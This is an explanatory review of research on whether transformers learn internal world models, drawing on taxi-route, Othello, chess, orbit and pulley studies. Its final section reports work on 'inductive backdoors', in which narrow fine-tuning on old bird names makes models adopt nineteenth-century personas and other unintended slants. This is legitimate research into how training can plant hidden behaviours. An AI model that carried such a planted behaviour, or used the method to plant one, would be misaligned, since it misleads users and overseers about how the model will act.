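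Clearing the background shows that it contributes to the errors. To test whether the wrong intersection also determines which illegal move the model makes, the researchers took 400 states in which the model had located the taxi correctly and strengthened a slightly active feature for a wrong intersection. At the strongest setting, the model's top move became illegal in 48% of cases, compared with 12% for a random change of the same size. Every illegal move in the 48% would have been legal at the wrong intersection, so the model was applying correct knowledge of the streets to the wrong place.

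### Why randomly placed errors are a poor baseline

The artificial errors in the original test were equally likely anywhere on a route. The model's own errors are concentrated in a few situations. Late-and-far states made up 5.4% of the states in the test rides but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves that ended rides. The risk in such a state was therefore

$$\frac{57.4 / 5.4}{42.6 / 94.6} \approx 24$$

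times as high as elsewhere.

The two kinds of error should also affect the rebuilt map differently. If someone changes one "N" to "W" in a correct route, the rest of the route still fits the real streets from the next corner. The algorithm can often repair the route by adding one short false street to that corner. If the model no longer tracks the taxi's position correctly, the moves that follow may fit a different part of the city, and the algorithm has to add a false street up to half a mile long to get there. The signal may also stay weak for several moves, so one ride can require several false streets.

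This could explain why the artificial errors did less damage even though they probably affected more routes. Beckmann and colleagues found illegal moves in only 8.5% of the model's rides. Most of the other unsuccessful rides presumably stayed on the streets but didn't reach the destination. The baseline's map was still cleaner, even though 20% of its routes had a changed move.

We would therefore expect a tangled map from a model with a false map, but also from a model with a good map that sometimes has the taxi's position wrong. The baseline can't distinguish between these two explanations because it only rules out a good map with randomly scattered errors. A better baseline would leave the map intact and occasionally move the taxi to the wrong intersection, mostly late in a ride and far from the destination, then continue the route with moves that are legal from there. If the map rebuilt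 from these routes looked like the one rebuilt from the model's routes, position errors alone could explain the tangle.

A low compression score, which seems to show that the model doesn't recognize when two routes end at the same place, raises a similar problem. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations at the end of both routes gave the correct intersection, so the mismatches must have arisen during the continuations.

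Moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes fixed lowered the compression score from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest, although the position readout at the end of the routes was correct in 419 of 420 cases. The score therefore depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is.

This doesn't make the model coherent in the strong sense, since it still often accepts different continuations after two equivalent routes. The activations show that the incoherence comes mainly from how the model tracks its position as it continues a route, and much less from its record of the intersections and streets.

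### How much the repairs restore

If the failures happen because the model loses track of its position, a stronger position signal should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the feature for the true intersection to the residual stream after every move and repeated the original tests.

| Measure | Before | After | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
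| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair prevents about two thirds of the illegal rides, which is good evidence for the explanation. It has much less effect on the other two measures. A stronger repair, or one applied at several layers, might help more, but the model may also have other problems. Without the repair, it stopped at the wrong place in about 11% of rides with detours, and a better position signal wouldn't necessarily prevent that. The researchers also had to supply the correct position, so the experiment identifies a cause of the errors but doesn't give the model a way to avoid them.

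Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, had already questioned whether distant destinations are a fair test of a model's map. Random walks teach a model little about how to reach a faraway place within 100 moves, so it may make an illegal turn because it can't plan that far ahead. They therefore tested only pairs up to 50 steps apart, while the original study allowed up to 100. Their ordinary model trained on random walks had a compression score of 0.65 on these shorter pairs, while Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.52 on the original test for what appears to be the same model. The restriction makes sense for testing the map, but it would overstate how well the model navigates.

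### What the training has to do with it

Teoh and colleagues trained a model both to predict the next token and to make its next activations predictable from its current activations and the next move. This should encourage it to keep a compact summary of the taxi's situation instead of repeatedly searching through the earlier moves.

On the shorter pairs, compression rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of legal routes with frequent random detours rose from 85% to 95%. But a model trained to predict several tokens ahead also reached 95% with detours despite a compression score of only 0.64, so the two measures evidently don't capture quite the same ability.

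The benefit was smaller on the original, longer pairs. On these, Beckmann and colleagues found compression scores of 0.523 for ordinary training and 0.556 with the added task, and success with detours rose by only one percentage point. The representation of the streets improved more clearly, with the probing score rising from 82% to 95%. This makes sense because predicting the next activations requires information about where each move leads.

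The researchers also followed a small random-walk model through its training. After 3,000 of 300,000 steps, its features gave the exact set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but the position readout was reliable for only 22% of them. A model can therefore learn which moves are legal before it can tell individual intersections apart, so Vafa and colleagues were right to distrust legal next turns as evidence of a map.

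The choice of routes had a much larger effect than the added training task. The two models trained on shortest paths have little that looks like a map when measured in the same way as the large random-walk model.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections with a reliable position readout | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Teleportation works in more than half of cases | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
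| Probing test for streets | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

The noisy-shortest-paths model is as large as the random-walk model and was trained on more text, about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion, counting repeats, so neither size nor the amount of training can explain its poor results. The routes are a more likely cause, because a model trained only on efficient routes has little chance to learn the other ways into and out of an intersection.

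The position readout may underestimate these models because it relies on averages. For the shortest-paths model, a trained probe recovered the position in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for averages. The activations therefore contain the taxi's position in the weak sense. But when the researchers used the probe's directions for teleportation, the edit worked in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averages. The low street scores are also hard to interpret, because the probes read even the current position poorly at intersections left out of their training.

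Even so, the original conclusion fits these two models much better than it fits the random-walk model. They can head in the right direction but, as far as the tests can show, have no reliable map of the streets. That would explain why they do so well on ordinary routes and why a single detour usually makes the shortest-paths model fail.

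## Illegal moves in models trained on Othello games

In the board game Othello, a single move can change many discs at once, so a model has much more to keep track of than with Manhattan taxi rides, where the streets stay fixed. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more enemy discs in an unbroken row, column or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

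### A board decoded from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on lists of Othello moves. The model, OthelloGPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. It received no rules and no picture of the board.

The researchers trained one model on 20 million synthetic games, in which both players chose random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games between people. In games outside the training data, the top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01% of positions for the synthetic model, 5.17% for the championship model, and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain the low rate, because a model trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still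 chose illegal moves in only 0.02% of positions.

Linear probes did poorly at classifying squares as black, white or empty, with error rates above 20%. More complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7% for the synthetic model, which suggested that the board had no simple representation. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes did poorly because of the choice of labels. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both colours, so the model can use the same computation for each.

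The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and Llama 2, and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

### Editing one disc

To test whether OthelloGPT uses this board, researchers edited it. Suppose Black is about to move. A2 is black, B2 and C2 are white, and D2 is empty. Black can play D2, which traps the two white discs. In the same column as C2, C3 is white and C4 is empty. If C2 were black, D2 would no longer trap anything, but C4 would become legal because it would trap C3. (Assume that no other lines matter.)

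The edit makes C2 black inside the model without changing the list of moves. The model first processes the game so far. Nanda and colleagues then take the probe's direction for "C2 belongs to the player about to move", $p$, and add a multiple of it to the residual stream $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

They repeat the edit at each layer, because information from before the edit can otherwise reach later layers and partly undo it. The model then scores all 60 squares. If it uses the edited board, D2 should drop out of its top moves and C4 should appear among them.

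The researchers did this for 1,000 positions. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's top ten moves and counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. The average was 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so an imperfect list has at least two errors, and at least 95% of the lists must have been perfect.

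Li and colleagues had achieved similar results earlier with a slower method that adjusts the activations until the probe reads the desired board. The method even worked on boards that can't arise in legal play, averaging 0.06 errors. The model can't have learned these positions from its training games, so the result is especially good evidence that it applies general knowledge of the rules to an internal board.

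### Many local rules

A programmer would normally update the board after each move, which can take 60 steps. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, and Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't repeatedly apply the latest changes to the previous board. It has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves at once.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Lin and co-workers, who found an early-layer neuron that helps to change the colour of trapped discs. The neuron is active when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the colour of the player who just moved. It doesn't do this for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

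Lin and co-workers found many other neurons that detect particular patterns on the board. Individual neurons fairly reliably detected about 91% of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal. Their best guess was that OthelloGPT relies on a bag of independent heuristics, as some models do in arithmetic, though they couldn't rule out that it also has a more general algorithm.

Local rules are weak evidence against an algorithm, however, because a program that checked every square at the same time would also consist of many small, separate checks. Whether the rules are always correct or only usually correct matters more. The rule for A4 is only usually correct, because it ignores the colours of B4 and C4.

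Nanda and colleagues found more evidence of shortcuts from about the middle of the game onward, when the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) instead describes a model that updates its board first and then uses it to predict legal moves. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the model's board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

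### How a local rule could cause an illegal move

Suppose White plays A4, trapping a black disc on B4 between A4 and a white disc on C4. B4 turns white, but D4 is black and should stay black. The rule for A4 still pushes D4 towards white, because B4 and C4 are both occupied.

Other rules usually correct this. If the rule for A4 pushes D4 towards white with a strength of 2 and the others push it towards black with a total strength of 5, the net push is 3 towards black. (These numbers are invented.) In a rare position where the others add up to only 1, the net push is 1 towards white. If D5 is black and D3 is empty, Black then seems able to trap D4 by playing D3. But D4 is actually black, so the move traps nothing and is illegal.

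The same list of moves would produce the same wrong board every time, so this error wouldn't be sampling noise. It would resemble a failure Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi model, where several wrong intersections, active at once, can together support an illegal turn.

Lin and co-workers saw the rule for A4 push squares the wrong way, but later layers corrected the mistake. The last part of the example, where the correction fails and leads to an illegal move, is still a conjecture.

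### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests from the taxi study to both versions of OthelloGPT. In Othello, the compression test uses different lists of moves that lead to the same board, and a detour is a random legal move.

| Measure | Synthetic games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
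| Legal games without detours | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% chance of a detour per move | 99% | 66% |
| Legal games, 10% chance | 97% | 5% |
| Legal games, 50% chance | 99% | 1% |

A game has about 60 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 45% of games should contain at least one. The championship model failed in 34% of games, so it failed in about three quarters of the games with a detour. The synthetic model was hardly affected, even when every detour was the legal move it ranked lowest.

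If the synthetic model does rely on a collection of local rules, its compression score means that those rules together treat the same board almost the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. A model can therefore be made of heuristics and still come close to having a world model in the strong sense.

Li and colleagues had already reported a large difference in illegal moves between the two models, although Vafa and colleagues write that earlier tests made them look similar. Li and colleagues' best probe for the championship model also got 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six per board. The model probably scored perfectly without detours because it was continuing its own games, which keeps it in familiar positions.

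Training on random games rewards a model more for tracking the board. If a position has ten equally likely legal moves, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 1/10, for an average training loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. A model that gives those ten moves and two illegal ones the same probability has a loss of ln 12, or about 2.48. To remove this difference, it has to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, which depends on the board and whose turn it is.

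In championship games, the next move depends on strategy as well as the rules. A move may be missing from the training data because it is illegal or because good players avoid it, and a model trained to predict the next move doesn't learn the difference. Strong players also leave large parts of the game unexplored, so a model can do well with rules that work only in the positions they prefer.

However, the synthetic training set was also about 180 times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate variety from quantity. The taxi models are somewhat better evidence for variety, because the set of random walks was only about three times as large as the set of noisy shortest paths. This difference may also have helped the random-walk model, though.

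### Searching for games that force an error

Detours may miss a model's worst weaknesses. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for them in 24 models trained on chess, which has more complicated rules than Othello. Their attacker plays White. At each turn, it tries every legal move and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply. The model plays Black with greedy decoding. An attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over.

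The researchers ran the attack from 1,000 openings from each model's training games. The table shows the results for models trained to predict the next token in random games.

| Training games | Legal moves in test games | Success of random opponent | Success of targeted attack | Targeted attacks that forced an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 96.3% | 95.4% | 99.6% | 84.2% |
| 2 million | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 69.5% |
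| 10 million | 99.9% | 67.3% | 97.2% | 44.5% |

Every model failed in some games, so none had fully learned the rules. But the overall attack success rates understate the largest model's ability to choose legal moves, because more than half of the successful attacks on it produced a false ending rather than an illegal move. A random opponent got it to make an illegal move in only 9.3% of games, close to the 7% expected from its error rate on ordinary games if it made about 50 moves per game. The targeted attack raised this to 44.5%, which shows that the errors are concentrated in positions an attacker can find, but not that such positions are common in ordinary play.

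Some of the models, especially those trained to predict all legal moves at once, suddenly became very unreliable when a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the models have no abstract board that is independent of the game's length. A simpler explanation may be that the GPT-2 architecture they used learns a separate embedding for each position in the text, and training never adjusts the embeddings for positions it doesn't reach. The failure could then come from a gap in the training data, like the one behind glitch tokens.

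A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust, but this depended on familiar openings. The targeted attack succeeded in just under 40% of games, but this rose to 67% after 20 random legal moves and 86% after 60. This resembles the championship model's trouble with detours. Still, the chess results show that random games alone don't guarantee that a model learns the rules, even with 10 million of them.

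Another attack used moves that maximized the error of a probe trained to decode the board. If the model's moves depended on the decoded board, this attack should have been effective. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54% of games, less often than random moves did. The researchers conclude that the decoded board has little or no causal role in most of their models.

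That conclusion may be too strong. The probes read the last layer, where the model has almost finished choosing its move and may no longer use its representation of the board. Editing that representation in earlier layers, as researchers did in OthelloGPT, would be a more direct test.

### Detecting a broken rule

Cao and colleagues studied the synthetic version of OthelloGPT and sorted illegal moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent.

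The model generated 1,000 games at temperature 1, and 885 of them contained no illegal moves. Roughly one move in 475 was illegal. In the earlier test, the model's top-ranked move was illegal only once in 10,000 positions, so most of the illegal moves in these games probably came from sampling lower-ranked moves, which greedy decoding would have avoided.

The paper also reports a cumulative probability of about 7% that the model has made at least one illegal move by late in the game. This probability would rise even if the risk were the same at every move, so it doesn't show that the model gets worse towards the end.

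The researchers took legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one to test whether illegal moves can be detected in the model's activations. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Another probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on moves to occupied squares.

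These probes needed labeled examples. The researchers also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves and measures how far the activations $z$ shift from one move to the next:

$$d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|$$

The detector compares the size of each shift with the usual size at that point in a legal game, then compares the four shifts starting at the suspect move with the four before it. It treats unusually small shifts in the later four as a sign of a violation. Its AUROC was about 0.68, rising to about 0.75 when the researchers first passed the activations through a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large set.

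The detector does better than chance but is not yet useful for monitoring. At the threshold the researchers chose, the simpler version caught 66% of the illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of the legal ones. If it did equally well on games the model generates, where about one move in 475 is illegal, only about one in 230 flagged moves would be illegal.

The inserted moves also differ from the model's own errors. The experiment shows that the activations change when the input breaks the rules, which may do little to explain why the model itself sometimes breaks them. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim and leave future work to test whether changing the activations can produce each kind of illegal move.

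### When the board is right and the move is wrong

If researchers can decode a model's board, they can check whether an illegal move would be legal on it. If it would be, this suggests that the model tracked the game incorrectly but applied the rules correctly. The same thing happened in the taxi model when researchers strengthened its representation of a wrong intersection, and each resulting illegal turn would have been legal at that intersection. If the move is illegal on the decoded board too, the error probably arose when the model used the board to choose a move, or the model used a shortcut that bypassed the board.

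Balogh and Jelasity made this comparison for the attack that tried to mislead the probe. For the model trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. But three quarters of this attack's successes were false endings rather than illegal moves. If the 14% is a share of all successes, about 58% of the actual illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board, and tracking errors could explain those moves.

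The evidence is clearer for a version that the researchers trained to report the board as well as predict moves. Its probe decoded the board almost perfectly in ordinary positions, yet the model still made illegal moves under attack. Only 5% of those moves were legal on the decoded board, or about 19% with the same correction, so a wrong board can't explain most of them. In those cases, the model had information that ruled out the move but didn't use it properly.

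An illegal move is thus weak evidence that a model has no internal board. For the synthetic OthelloGPT, the edits are much stronger evidence that it has one and normally uses it. The championship model's failures after detours are more informative than a single illegal move because they fit its poor compression and distinction scores. These results suggest that this model has learned many regularities of expert play but doesn't track the board reliably.

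## Nonsensical laws of gravity from a model that predicts orbits

A model trained on expert Othello games can continue them well without tracking the board reliably. Astronomers could likewise predict orbits before they could explain them. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applies far beyond planets.

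In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity. They concluded that it did not, because when they trained it further to predict forces, its answers implied bizarre laws of gravity.

### Accurate orbits, strange forces

The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They recorded the planets' positions every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. Each coordinate could range from −50 to 50 AU (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and they divided this range into 7,000 bins, which served as tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next position.

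The model predicted orbits in new systems very accurately, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet hasn't moved.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

$G$ is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. To see whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers *fine-tuned* it, meaning they continued its training on a small amount of data for a new task. They gave it the orbits of our solar system's eight planets, with the correct force at 1% of the points. Its force predictions for the other points were poor.

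They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They then applied *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to five random samples of its predictions. It found a different formula each time, and never Newton's. The first was

$$F \propto \left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)}\right) + 1.45\right) \times \frac{1}{\frac{1}{r} + m_2}$$

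The control was an "oracle", a simple program that receives the true masses, positions and velocities and predicts a force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the method can work when the predictions are good.

### The same task for general language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without fine-tuning. They gave the models 450 positions of a planet and an "outcome" for ten of them, then asked for the remaining outcomes. They didn't tell the models that the outcomes were forces.

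Ten examples are more than enough to predict the missing outcome for anyone who thinks of gravity. In the paper's printed prompt, the planet has an outcome of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.06, −7.01). Its squared distance from the star is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728.3, and multiplying this by the outcome gives 0.02118. Under Newton's law, that product is the same everywhere on the orbit. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the missing outcome should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

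Most of the models' predictions were poor, though the formulas fitted to those predictions were simpler than the ones fitted to the transformer's. All three models can produce Newton's law when prompted, so they evidently failed to detect that it applied. The test covered only five orbits, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### The inductive bias probe

Checking a model's formula for force is one way to test for Newtonian mechanics, but the paper's main method, the *inductive bias probe*, is more general. *Inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. For example, someone who understands Othello would expect two move sequences that lead to the same board to have the same value in any task that depends only on the board.

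To test a model for this tendency, the researchers give each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labeled lists of moves. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If the model relies on the board, each fine-tuned copy should predict the same label for two lists that lead to the same board, and its predictions for lists that lead to different boards should match only by chance.

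On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. For orbits, the labels were numbers computed from the true masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned models often made similar predictions for very different physical states, and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers then looked for what the models used instead. Different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and the transformer was worse at telling such boards apart (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). All five types of network they tested had this gap, both in Othello and in a simple world with five positions on a line. The researchers conclude that the models group states by their permitted next tokens, much as the taxi model gives similar features to intersections with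 the same exits. When they fine-tuned a model to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong but the set of legal moves exactly right.

This grouping makes sense for a model trained to predict moves, but it is only partial, since a score of 0.46 is well above zero. Boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs, which could explain some of the gap.

There is also reason to doubt the probe itself. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning to predict moves hadn't helped. Yet after both versions were fine-tuned to predict which colour had more discs, the model trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The random labels may explain the conflict, because the probe penalises a model for predicting similar labels for similar boards, even though that is a sensible way to use the board.

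### Five formulas from one model

Vafa and colleagues drew their five samples at random from one fine-tuned model's predictions on one set of test orbits. They write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but a fixed model can't follow a different law in each draw. The formulas must have changed because no short formula fitted the model's predictions well, so the search returned a different poor fit each time.

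Some of the formulas are also less strange than they look. The second was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Planets in the simulation have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if $m_1$ is in solar masses, $2.19\,m_1$ is nearly zero and the formula is effectively a constant, about 0.5403. The third was $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$. For a planet with a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's mass, changing the mass by 1% takes the sine through about 76 cycles. Such a formula can assign an almost arbitrary number to each planet, which suggests that the search was fitting noise.

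The comparison with the oracle was unfair in one respect, because the oracle received the planet's mass directly, while the positions given to the model contain practically no information about it. The gravitational force on a planet is proportional to its mass $m_1$, so $m_1$ cancels out of the acceleration, and a heavy planet follows the same orbit as a light one. The researchers partly compensated for this by including two labeled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, but the model could benefit only if it recognized the orbit.

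Other results in the paper don't have this problem. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so both bodies move visibly and their motion reveals both masses. Symbolic regression on this model's predictions gave $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$. Between 10 and 20 AU, Newton's force falls by a factor of 4, while this one falls by a factor of about 22,000.

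The fine-tuned models predicted forces badly, although the formulas are a poor guide to what the models had learned. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa concludes that "there seems to be a long way to go", even for basic mechanics.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

A model may not need forces to predict positions. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position $\vec{r}$ approximately as

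$$\vec{r}(t + \Delta t) \approx 2\vec{r}(t) - \vec{r}(t - \Delta t) + \vec{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the acceleration $\vec{a}$ bends the path towards the star. With one-week steps, gravity bends the Earth's path by about 0.0145 AU per step, almost exactly the width of one of the model's bins. For Jupiter the bend is about a 27th of a bin, which is too small to detect from the last two tokens. With six-month steps the approximation fails for the Earth, which covers half its orbit in that time. Fitting a curve to many earlier positions is a better strategy for this data.

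In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu (2026) compares the model to people who can predict a ball's flight without knowing any equations. He argues that several world models can predict the same data equally well. To test this idea in *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simpler orbits around a single fixed star and changed how the models received the positions.

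Liu and colleagues blame part of the original failure on the bins. Before training, the embeddings of two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of any other two, so the model has to learn which bins are close together. In the original model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. They call this a "deal breaker", since the force depends on distance. That seems too strong, because the embeddings are only the model's input, and its accurate forecasts suggest that later layers make up for much of the problem.

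Using the coordinates directly instead of binning them avoids the problem, but small errors then build up until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the forecasts much more stable.

The researchers then varied how many past positions the model could use and probed its activations for forces and the shape and orientation of the ellipse. The table shows the approximate $R^2$ of the best probes.

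| Quantity | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the short-context model Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian model made better long-range forecasts, so ordinary training on prediction would favour it. Liu suggests that more varied tasks might favour Newton's approach, because fitting ellipses is useless for chaotic motion.

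The labels exaggerate the contrast, since an $R^2$ of 0.9 means that each model also encodes the other's quantities fairly well. Because the star never changed, the force depended only on the planet's position, so the experiment doesn't show that a short context would lead a model to the full law, which includes both masses.

### Forces in the model before fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the model already represented forces before fine-tuning, which damaged the representation. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the model's activations without changing the model. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the model must have done part of the computation. The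 fully fine-tuned model reached 0.05.

Fine-tuning changed the later layers most. The neurons with the largest changes encoded speed and distance less strongly than before, but encoded mass as strongly as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, since the planets in our solar system all orbit the same star. But that can't explain the strange formulas, which came from systems with many different stars.

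Their comparison also seems to favour the probe. The probe learned from 10,000 examples across many systems, whereas the fine-tuned model apparently learned from eight orbits. They list a learning rate for fine-tuning that is five times the one Vafa and colleagues found worked best.

Symbolic regression produced odd formulas for the successful probe too. The best was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover sine term, which the paper counts as a recovery of the inverse-square law. The simplest was $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, in which the force grows with distance. If symbolic regression can produce such a formula from predictions with a correlation of 0.91, a strange formula is only weak evidence that a model has no representation of force.

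A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.83 at most, close to the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found in their long-context model. Both teams therefore found an approximate record of the force, which is a world model in the weak sense. Neither team edited that record to see whether the predicted orbit would change, so we don't know whether the models use it. The probe results are also compatible with the original finding that the model doesn't use Newtonian mechanics when it learns a new task from a few examples.

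In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict both the next token and a physical quantity. Better predictions of the quantity did not always make long forecasts more reliable. Training the models to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, did improve their forecasts, although they did not use that extra output when forecasting.

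### Counting pulleys

Unlike the orbit models, which learned from coordinates alone, commercial language models were trained on a great deal of text about mechanics. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested several of these language models on pulley systems. A system's *mechanical advantage* is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but has to pull the rope twice as far.

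Claude 3 Opus and three versions of GPT-4 received each diagram as drawing code, not as an image. The true advantage ranged from 1 to 5. The models gave the exact number in only 23% to 26% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five values. But their estimates tended to rise with the true value, and irrelevant features, such as rope thickness and ceiling height, had no detectable effect.

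The number of pulleys predicted the models' estimates best. Counting pulleys is a reasonable heuristic, since systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage, but it fails when a pulley only redirects the rope. Robertson and Wolff had added such pulleys to some diagrams. Once they accounted for the number of pulleys and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true mechanical advantage.

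The researchers next paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts and asked the models which had the greater advantage. The models chose the working system 81% of the time on average, so they weren't only counting parts. But their explanations were often wrong. GPT-4 once chose correctly but explained that the system had more pulleys, when both had three.

In the last experiment, the useless system looked properly connected, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o chose correctly in 55% of cases and Claude 3 Opus in 46%, about what guessing would give. GPT-4o probably scored slightly above chance by accident, because when it chose correctly between two diagrams, it was no more likely to choose correctly after they swapped sides.

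Robertson and Wolff conclude that the evidence gives "mixed support" to the idea that language models reason with world models. The models picked out relevant parts and detected when a system was in pieces, but couldn't follow how a force passes through it. A simpler reading is that the models combined a pulley count with a rough check for disorder. Both cues are the same for the two systems in the last experiment, so this reading correctly predicts a result near 50%. Robertson and Wolff acknowledge that outputs alone can't settle what the models represent, and that similar diagrams may have been in their training data. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be able to trace the rope.

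## Odd behaviour that spreads after further training: old bird names and goblins

Fine-tuning the orbit models on forces didn't teach them a general law, but in other cases a narrow round of further training has changed a model's behaviour far more widely than intended. Models fine-tuned on old bird names began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, and several generations of ChatGPT models kept bringing up goblins. Both behaviours recurred far too often to be sampling noise.

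### From bird names to the telegraph

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to give outdated bird names from John James Audubon's nineteenth-century book *The Birds of America*, such as "white-headed eagle" for the bald eagle. The models then often answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. One named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Models fine-tuned on modern bird names didn't do this, so the age of the names must have mattered, not just the training on birds.

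In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) count six datasets of this kind in the same study. One consists of city names, and the side effects include other historical personas and a pro-Israel slant. They add that such effects don't always recur when researchers repeat the fine-tuning on the same data.

A list of bird names contains nothing about telegraphs. The model must have learned that connection earlier, during pretraining, when it read old names mostly in old texts. A rough calculation shows how quickly a few names could point to an era. Suppose the model initially treats a nineteenth-century speaker as 1,000 times less probable than a modern one, and an old bird name is ten times as probable from the nineteenth-century speaker. After $n$ old names, the odds in favour of that speaker are

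$$\frac{10^n}{1000}$$

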